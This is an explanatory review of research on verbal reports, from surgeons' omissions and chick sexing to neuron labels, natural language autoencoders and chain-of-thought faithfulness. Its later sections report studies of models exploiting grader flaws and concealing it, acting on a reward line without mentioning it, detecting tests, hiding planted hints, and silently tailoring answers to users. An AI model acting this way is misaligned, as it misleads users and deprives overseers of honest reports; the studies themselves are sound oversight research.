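A report can leave performance unchanged and still omit most of what went on. Hurlburt objected that thinking aloud reduces experience, which has many dimensions, to a single line of speech. His own participants sometimes took half an hour to describe one second of experience, and often reported pictures and words occurring at the same moment. Ericsson and Simon agreed that the reports were incomplete. They quoted the psychologist Karl Duncker, who had written that a transcript is fairly reliable "only for what it positively contains."

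In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot showed strong chess players positions from unfamiliar games and had them choose a move while thinking aloud. In this work and in later studies of other fields, experts talked about planning, weighing alternatives and working out consequences. According to Ericsson and Simon, this shows that experts have not made their thinking automatic. But de Groot also noticed that grandmasters tended not to mention information that led them directly to a move. Experts may be able to report their deliberation quite well but still say little about how they recognized which moves were worth considering.

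These omissions matter when an expert teaches. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) note in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* that surgical training relies heavily on experts giving complete and accurate descriptions, but research in several fields suggests that experts often leave out critical information about their judgments and decisions.

Researchers use cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods, to recover what experts leave out. An interviewer typically questions several experts separately about the same procedure. For each step, she asks what they do, how they do it, how they know when to do it, and what else they might have done. The experts then correct the written account, and the interviewer combines their versions into one list.

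One team videotaped three colorectal surgeons as they taught colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons and drew up a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions. While teaching, one surgeon had described 50% of the steps and 43% of the decisions. Another had described 30% of the steps and 25% of the decisions, and the third had described 26% of the steps and 38% of the decisions.

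In that study, the fuller record came from the same surgeons whose teaching the researchers were checking. Another team recorded three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck, and compared their teaching with a list of actions and decisions based on interviews with three others. The teachers left out about half of the actions and nearly three quarters of the decisions.

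Even a careful interview with one expert can miss many of the steps in a skill. Researchers combined three surgeons' lists of steps for simpler skills, such as stitching a wound and splinting a hand, and the combined lists had between 12 and 29 steps. Depending on the skill, each surgeon missed 27% to 40% of the steps on average, and only 30% to 48% of the steps were on all three surgeons' lists.

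Some of these gaps may not be omissions, because surgeons can stitch a wound differently, and one who does not mention a step may not perform it. A teacher may also skip what she thinks the trainee already knows, or have no time to explain while operating. The fuller list also comes from verbal reports, so it could include steps that experts believe they take but don't. A videotape can confirm that a surgeon moved her hand, but not why she decided to move it.

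In the interviews, the surgeons could put many of the missing steps into words once somebody asked the right questions, which suggests that much of this knowledge was not tacit in Polanyi's sense. They had not thought to mention the steps, perhaps because they no longer had to attend to them.

A more useful test is whether trainees learn better from the fuller account. In a 2004 trial, Velmahos and colleagues randomly assigned 26 new surgical interns to learn to put a catheter into a large central vein, either in a laboratory course based on cognitive task analysis or through the usual training on the wards. Interns who took the course later needed about half as many attempts to find the vein in real patients. This result is encouraging and does not depend on anyone's report. But the course was additional teaching, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the recovered steps from the effect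 of more teaching.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers want female chicks, but male and female chicks look almost identical on the day they hatch. Professional sexers hold the chick upside down, open the vent under its tail and look inside for less than half a second. The best sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. Reaching this level traditionally took years of practice, and people often cite chick sexing as a skill that nobody can explain.

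In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar put part of the skill of sexing chicks into a single page of instructions. Biederman studied how people recognize objects from simple differences in shape, and he and Shiffrar looked for such a difference in photographs of the vent. They had help from a man who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They found that a small bead of tissue usually bulges in males and is flat or hollow in females. The instructions told people where to find the bead and what shape to look for.

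People with no experience judged 18 photographs, read the instructions, and judged the photographs again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from about 60%, a little better than guessing, to 84%. A small group of professional sexers scored 72% on the same photographs. The correlation between the novices' and the professionals' answers about individual chicks also rose, from .21 to .82, which suggests that the professionals were using the shape of the bead or something closely related to it.

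The novices had not become chick sexers. They judged photographs, so they didn't have to open the vent of a live chick and find the bead in half a second, which presumably still takes a lot of practice. The professionals scored well below their usual 98% because Biederman and Shiffrar had included rare and difficult cases, and because a photograph is a poor substitute for a live chick. Polanyi could have said that the novices had learned a fact about chicks but not the skill of sexing them.

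Still, with the instructions, beginners learned in about a minute something that had seemed to require long experience. The visual cue could be described, even though the sexers had difficulty explaining how they judged. Putting it into words took someone who knew how to describe shapes and could test a description on people who had never seen the inside of a vent.

### Rules for expert systems

Biederman and Shiffrar presented their work partly as an analysis for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying a long list of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Programmers got such rules by interviewing specialists, who often struggled to state them. Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of this research, called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in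 building expert systems. One remedy was to run an unfinished program on real cases, because a doctor who could not list all her rules could often say what was wrong with a particular conclusion and which rule would correct it.

Another remedy was to derive rules from examples instead of interviewing the expert. In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases, one based on a plant pathologist's statements and one that a computer had worked out from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new plants, the computer's rules ranked the correct disease first about 98% of the time, compared with 72% for the pathologist's rules. Some of that gap may come from knowledge the researchers lost in turning his statements into rules, rather than from knowledge he couldn't put into words.

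### Thousands of recordings

In early think-aloud studies, someone had to transcribe every recording and work out what each remark meant, so many classic studies had only a few participants. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, used AI models to do most of this work. They had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24).

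Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then turned each transcript into a diagram of the calculations the player had tried, in order. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took them more than eight hours each on average. The model coded nearly 5,000 attempts in under two hours for $74. Its diagrams usually looked sensible, but they matched the researchers' diagrams somewhat less closely than the two researchers' diagrams matched each other.

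Another 60 people played without instructions to think aloud. They solved 53% of the problems, while people who thought aloud solved 49% of the same ones, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people who thought aloud also took about 6% longer. Since each problem had a three-minute limit, the slower pace alone could have kept them from solving some problems. The 4-point difference is close to the small average drop in performance in the 2011 meta-analysis, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both groups found much the same problems hard, which suggests that talking did not greatly change how people approached them.

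However, Wurgaft and colleagues discarded more than a fifth of the think-aloud attempts, mostly because the player had said nothing relevant, and they could not screen the silent group in the same way. If players who ignored the instruction to talk were also better or worse at arithmetic, leaving them out would have skewed the comparison.

With so many transcripts, the researchers could measure habits that a study of five people would miss. Players who failed to solve a problem had usually tried more calculations than players who succeeded. Only 9% of attempts included a subgoal, such as making a 4 and a 6 to multiply together, and more than half of the players never mentioned one. Duncker's warning applies here, because the transcripts don't show whether players rarely set subgoals or set them without saying so.

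## Written explanations of neurons and activations

Language models can also describe what happens inside other networks. Raw activations are numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so researchers have a model describe them in English. The researchers can see all of these numbers and change any of them to see what happens. But they have no correct description to compare the model's with, so it is still hard to tell whether the model's description is true.

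### Labels for single neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote down what they had in common, such as "days of the week." It then used the label to predict the neuron's activations on a set of passages. The label's score was the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

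A label can score well by describing something that often appears alongside what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to fractions. Recipes are full of fractions, so the passages GPT-4 reads are all recipes, and GPT-4 labels the neuron "cooking measurements."

| Passage | Real activation | Activation predicted from the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 cup of sugar | 9 | 8 |
| 3/4 teaspoon of salt | 7 | 8 |
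| 1/3 cup of milk | 8 | 9 |
| The train was late | 0 | 0 |
| She closed the window | 0 | 0 |
| A letter from the bank | 0 | 0 |
| *New passages* | | |
| A 1/2-inch drill bit | 8 | 0 |
| 1/4 mile down the road | 7 | 0 |
| Two tablespoons of butter | 0 | 8 |
| A pinch of pepper | 0 | 7 |

The label scores .99 on the first six passages because every cooking measurement in them includes a fraction. The score falls to .28 when the other four are added. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues themselves warned of this and added that such a label may fail when the data change.

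Each score was calculated from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that a wrong label could easily go undetected. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001." The mistake can lower the score only if at least one of the random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five will.

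Huang and colleagues then tested 300 labels drawn at random from those that had scored at least .8, a score reached by the labels of fewer than 1% of the neurons. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fitted it. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fitted the label. The neurons responded to only 64% of the words that fitted their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the words the neurons responded to. A neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia.

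Some labels were too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of the full set contained the phrase "related to," and it is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks.

A neuron may respond to a concept without affecting how the model uses it, so Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing neurons' activations changed the model's answers. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, then giving them the values they take for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers made such swaps in tasks such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer no more often than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by how closely their actual activations followed the relevant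 words changed it far more often. No single neuron changed the model's behavior on any task.

The labels could still be true, since a neuron might respond to names of countries but contribute little to recalling capitals, or be one of hundreds that contribute. But using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would usually have worked about as well as picking neurons at random.

Partly because concepts are spread across neurons in this way, researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a few components from a large learned set. Many of these components correspond to recognizable concepts. They still need labels, which usually come from a method like that of Bills and colleagues and are open to the same doubts.

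### From an activation to English and back

A natural language autoencoder describes a whole activation in a few sentences, rather than labeling a fixed set of components, and then tests the description by trying to reconstruct the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method, and auditors at Anthropic already use it to examine new models before release.

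The system has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would normally enter the model, and writes four or five short remarks about it. The reconstructor reads only those remarks and produces a list of numbers. During training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to favor those that lead to the best reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns to recover activations from the descriptions. Both try to minimize the same error:

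error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, both lists of numbers. The squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If an activation had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstruction were 0.8 and 0.6, the squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

To judge whether an error is large, the developers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

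variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the average error were 0.08 for the reconstructions and 0.25 for the constant guess, the system would explain 0.68 of the variance. A perfect system would score 1, and one no better than the constant guess would score 0. The systems that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In its public announcement, Anthropic said that it considers an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But the error formula does not reward a description for being true or readable. The descriptions are in English because both parts of the system first learn from guesses written by another Claude model, which reads passages and guesses what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting from that style. In some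 early runs without the initial training, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

The finished descriptions contain many invented details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training, although the descriptions became more informative in other ways. General claims were more reliable than specific ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details.

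The developers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring words, and treating the results as hypotheses to check by other methods.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a description is true. They contrast reconstruction with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A component linked to Texas became active before the model answered "Austin." When the researchers replaced it with a component linked to California, the model answered "Sacramento." If the original component had not stood for the state, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

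An explanation can produce an accurate reconstruction of an activation even if part of the explanation is false. Suppose a verbalizer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. The second part is a claim about what the state does. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction. Similarly, "the walnut armchair by the window, which costs $900 because of its carving" identifies the right chair even if the carving had no effect on the price.

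Zhang and Turner's main experiment supports this argument. They trained two systems for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. One was first trained on Claude's ordinary guesses, and the other on guesses Claude had deliberately made false. By the end of training, the first system explained 0.70 of the variance and the second 0.68. But when another model compared the second system's claims with the passages, it judged 99.3% of the claims implausible. The first system's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training.

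The second system's descriptions were partly accurate. Even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a system trained only on the part of each guess about that word still explained 0.67 of the variance. A few true words may therefore have provided most of the information that identified the activation, while the rest of the description could be almost anything.

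Training removes some kinds of useless text. Zhang and Turner also added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to all of Claude's guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it completely within the first 12% of the main training stage. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping to identify anything. A false account of what an activation does is more likely to survive training if its wording changes with the activation.

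Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a single false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the text, not about what the model was doing with it. They also point out that false claims close to the topic mattered more than unrelated false claims. This suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is in meaning to the text, and true claims about a text are usually close.

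Sometimes an auditor only needs a description to identify what an activation represents. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian long before the model began writing in it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions didn't explain why the model associated the user with Russian, but they led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The researchers then found training examples that paired English translations of prompts with replies still in the original language.

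### Editing a description to change the model

The developers also used descriptions to change the model's activations. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally rhymed with "rabbit." The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse," "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that point.

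With a large enough push, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house." The method worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat."

This is good evidence that the activation at the end of the first line influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the original description was true. The difference between a text about a mouse and the same text about a rabbit pushes the model toward mice, and that might have worked even if the model had not yet settled on "rabbit." A useful control would be to make the same edit to a description that wrongly mentioned a rabbit. If the model still switched to "mouse," a successful edit would not show whether a description was true.

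The developers also recognized that an edit containing "mouse" might simply make the word more likely. In another test, the edit did not name the answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the developers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random alteration. However, the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public interface.

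Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits changed the model's output, but suggest that the altered activation may have worked much as a written instruction about penalties would. They also point out that the evidence for the description came from the model's behavior, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, but the reconstructor is still useful because it can easily turn a claim into an intervention, which Šekrst and Geld propose doing routinely. If editing a claim does not change the reconstruction, readers should treat the claim as unverified. Otherwise, researchers can use the difference between the two reconstructions to alter the model and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

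### Hypotheses that are hard to check

The developers' advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses works well when there is other evidence to check them against. In one audit, the developers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and results from a separate method of tracing influences inside the model supported this.

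Šekrst and Geld object that such evidence is least available where auditors most want the method, such as when checking whether a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this suspicion by reading descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure also tended to fall when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

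These results show that something inside the model differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference could be a response to the artificial style of test prompts, which would produce the same results as a belief about being tested. The developers recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations, and do not treat it as an estimate of how strongly the model holds such a belief.

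Researchers can train a hidden goal into a model so that they know the correct answer, much as psychologists stage a robbery so that they know who did it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to conceal this. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Using the descriptions, an AI agent identified the root cause of the behavior without access to the training data. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this.

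However, the verbalizer in this test had started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those traces instead of from the activation it was reading.

### A second model as the reader

Comparing these systems with people who explain themselves can mislead, because a verbalizer is a separate model, even when it starts as a copy of the model it describes. It reads one activation from one layer after the fact, more like a radiologist reading a scan than a patient describing a pain. It may fill gaps with plausible guesses, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do, but its mistakes are not evidence of how well the model under study could report on itself.

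Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some advantage in this arrangement over asking the model afterward whether a conversation had been a test. If asked, the model could reread the whole conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached at the time, or it might answer dishonestly.

A verbalizer is an outside observer, so it should at least do better than one that sees less. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares two earlier methods of describing activations with simply having the model read the text, using questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better method and reading the text both averaged 64% correct. With Ministral, reading the text did better, by 68% to 61%. Li and colleagues also tested pairs of models with different factual knowledge, and found that the descriptions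 often reflected the verbalizer's knowledge instead of the other model's.

The Claude evaluations have a similar weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on every test they used to show that descriptions became more informative.

Newer experiments give better evidence that verbalizers use the activation itself. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of each of four models. Each copy hinted at a different secret word ("moon," "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The three copies of a model received identical prompts, none of which contained the secret words. The verbalizers were trained only on the original models, so they could not have learned the secret words from the fine-tuned copies in training. The verbalizers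 named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions in the text, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions change as expected when activations are added and subtracted. If a model represents words in a regular way, taking the activation for "king," subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to the activation for "queen." Across thousands of such combinations, the verbalizers named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time when the researchers used the activation at the word itself. The verbalizers almost never named the subtracted word, even though it was closely related to one of the added words.

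How useful a description of activations is also depends on which model would otherwise read the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts about passages, such as the writer's native language or the period in which a book appeared. It was almost always more accurate reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the passages. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the passages alone.

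The evidence is less encouraging when the task is to find a cause. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the error. Another model then tried to work this out from a verbalizer's description. The second model's accuracy rose early in the verbalizer's training and then stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped.

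Bazzani and Mossing also cite a test by Karvonen and colleagues, in which natural language autoencoders and several other methods were no better than reading the transcript alone for predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. Smith and Miller raised a similar difficulty about the participants in the job applicant experiment.

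### Attempts to make the descriptions more reliable

Šekrst and Geld recommend presenting claims that identify a state separately from claims about what it does, and publishing the rate of false claims alongside the reconstruction score. This would make the descriptions easier to judge, but not more accurate. Other researchers have tried to change what the training rewards.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the usefulness and truth of written descriptions of activations separately. One judge tried to answer questions about a passage from the description alone, while another checked each claim in the description against the passage. For the four systems Anthropic had released publicly, the first judge identified properties of the passage correctly 79% to 86% of the time, but the second found that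 76% to 93% of the claims had no support in the passage or contradicted it.

When Lek and colleagues trained new systems by the same method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The method's developers had found that the rate stayed flat with Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, so each result may be correct for its own systems. Some claims that the text so far doesn't support may also be true of the activation, such as a mention of the rabbit before it appears in the poem.

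Lek and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and the description narrows this to east or west. East and west cancel out when averaged, just as all four directions do, so the reconstructor's best guess is no closer, on average, than without the description. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for the description, even though it is informative.

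Flow-NLA instead models the whole range of activations that fit a description. The reconstructor is given the real activation with random noise added, and uses the description to help remove the noise. If the noisy version leaves both east and north possible, a description that rules out north now helps recover the original. The table compares the results with those of the usual method.

| | Unsupported claims, usual method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Properties identified, usual method | Properties identified, Flow-NLA |
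|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% | 84% | 84% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% | 78% | 78% |

Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims and was about as useful, but most of its claims still had no support in the text.

Bazzani and Mossing had a judge reward true claims and penalize false ones. When the judge did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. When it did this only briefly at the end, false claims became less common and the descriptions were otherwise little worse. But the judge could reward only claims it could check against the text. Readers can check those themselves, and need more help with claims about what the model is doing.

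More training does not reliably help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, after the early stages of training, descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims by replacing one claim at a time with a false one. In a released system for Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound, because a related test succeeded only 28% of the time in detecting a topic that the activation was known to contain. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be only about 7%.

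Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and the reconstructor can develop a private code. He trained small systems on invented stories and marketplace scenes, so that he knew exactly what each description should contain. In every run with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on some false statements. In a hypothetical case, the verbalizer might write that a seller lives in Boston whenever the price is high, and the reconstructor would learn to read "Boston" as a high price. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of the false statements but could still use the true ones.

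Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and found little sign of any. But a false statement about Boston would still mention Boston in French, so a code that used such statements could pass their test.

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the system that reads it. During training, small added predictors learn to predict chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the invented scenes, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a very small pretrained language model, a simple statistical test could recover the chosen facts from the activations, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly less than half the time.

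That statistical test may be more useful than the verbalizer's prose because it provides an independent check on that prose. It ranked true claims about the chosen facts above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. It remained almost as accurate when Dingeto edited descriptions to contain lies but still score high on reconstruction. But developers have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't reveal a goal they didn't think to look for.

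## Reasons that language models give for their answers

Users of a language model rarely see descriptions of its activations, but they do see the reasons it gives, which come in two kinds. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, much as writing down 144 and 720 helps a person multiply 24 by 36. An explanation that the user asks for after the answer cannot have influenced it. The model writes this explanation in a further computation, with the question and the answer as input, and might write much the same explanation for an answer it had not produced.

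A model writes a chain of thought before its answer and a later explanation after it, so the two fail in different ways. A chain of thought may omit something that influenced the answer, or include steps that made no difference to it. A later explanation may be entirely false without affecting the answer. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction between thinking aloud and explaining oneself, but the comparison is loose. A person who thinks aloud voices thoughts that would have occurred anyway, whereas a model that writes out its steps can often solve problems it would otherwise get wrong.

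### Planted hints

Much of the evidence on chains of thought comes from experiments in which researchers plant a hint.

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. In a new conversation, they ask the same question with a hint toward another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)."
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to A.
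4. They check whether the chain of thought in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Researchers can compare a model's answers with and without a hint to measure the hint's effect independently of the model's explanation. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, they also have to allow for switches that would have happened without the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added suggested answers, or patterns in the labels of worked examples, to hard reasoning questions. These additions shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, then let the model answer. If damaging the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it. How much the answers depended on the reasoning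 varied a good deal from task to task, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the signs of unfaithfulness were clearer in larger models. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use both methods.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. Further training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

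These experiments resemble the stocking study, in which the position of the stockings influenced shoppers' choices, but the shoppers gave other reasons. One advantage over that study is that researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the hint as often as they like, and the model keeps no memory of earlier attempts. This removes most of Smith and Miller's objection to comparing group averages.

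An advantage of the stocking study is that the interviewer asked shoppers about the influence, and they denied it. In hint experiments, researchers usually don't ask the model about the hint, so a chain of thought that never mentions it has omitted an influence but not denied it.

Acknowledging the hint is also not evidence of introspection, because anyone who read the prompt and the answer would guess that the professor's opinion had played a part. A model could therefore get a perfect score using only information available to an outsider. The score is still useful to people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because they want to know whether influences appear in the text at all.

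### Hints in newer models

Young repeated Chen and colleagues' design with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints that appealed to an expert's opinion, some of these methods agreed little more than chance would predict. Small differences between models in such tests are therefore very weak evidence that the models really differ.

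Reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a shorter answer for the user, which may also include reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 10,506 cases where the model had followed a misleading hint.

| Type of hint | What the model sees | Reasoning mentions the hint, answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | An answer it supposedly gave earlier | 72% |
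| Unethical information | A message that it has unauthorized access to the answer | 63% |
| Grader | Code that seems to mark the question | 56% |
| Metadata | A data label containing the answer | 55% |
| Visual pattern | A pattern that points to one option | 41% |
| Sycophancy | A professor's opinion | 39% |

Overall, models mentioned the hint only in their reasoning in 55% of cases, so someone who read only the answers would miss those mentions. They mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 32% of cases, and in neither in 12%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed hints in 819 cases and never mentioned one in its answer.

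But Young identified mentions by searching for keywords, including "pattern," "source" and "evaluation," which also appear in ordinary reasoning about a science question. A model may also name the professor only to reject the professor's opinion. *Lie to Me* interprets the gap between reasoning and answers as a sign that models recognize the influence of hints and systematically suppress it. But a short answer may simply omit most of a long chain of thought, and counting keywords cannot distinguish this from suppression.

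Models that work as agents also read emails, files and search results, which can influence an answer more subtly than a professor's opinion. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer them. It came either in the user's message or through a tool that the model appeared to have called.

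Another model judged whether each answer took the user's side and whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. To combine the two judgments, the researchers calculated how often an answer took the user's side without any such record:

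silent rate = F × (1 − D)

The silent rate is F × (1 − D), where F is the share of answers that took the user's side and D is the share of those answers for which the reasoning recorded that decision. If half of the answers took the user's side and the reasoning recorded that decision for 40% of them, the silent rate would be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Depending on the model, the silent rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for evidence that came through a tool.

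Chance agreement may explain some of this gap. The researchers used only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but each question had just two sides, and answers took the user's side only 43% to 58% of the time. A model that agreed with the user by chance had no decision to record. If evidence from tools influenced the models less, chance would account for more of the agreement in those cases, and the silent rate could rise even if the models were just as open.

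Asking the models to be open about their sources did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told them to say where each piece of information came from and how it had shaped the answer, the gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the silent rate rose for evidence in the user's message. The researchers also used GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, to spot tailored answers. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and reading the chain of thought as well as the answer added at most 0.02.

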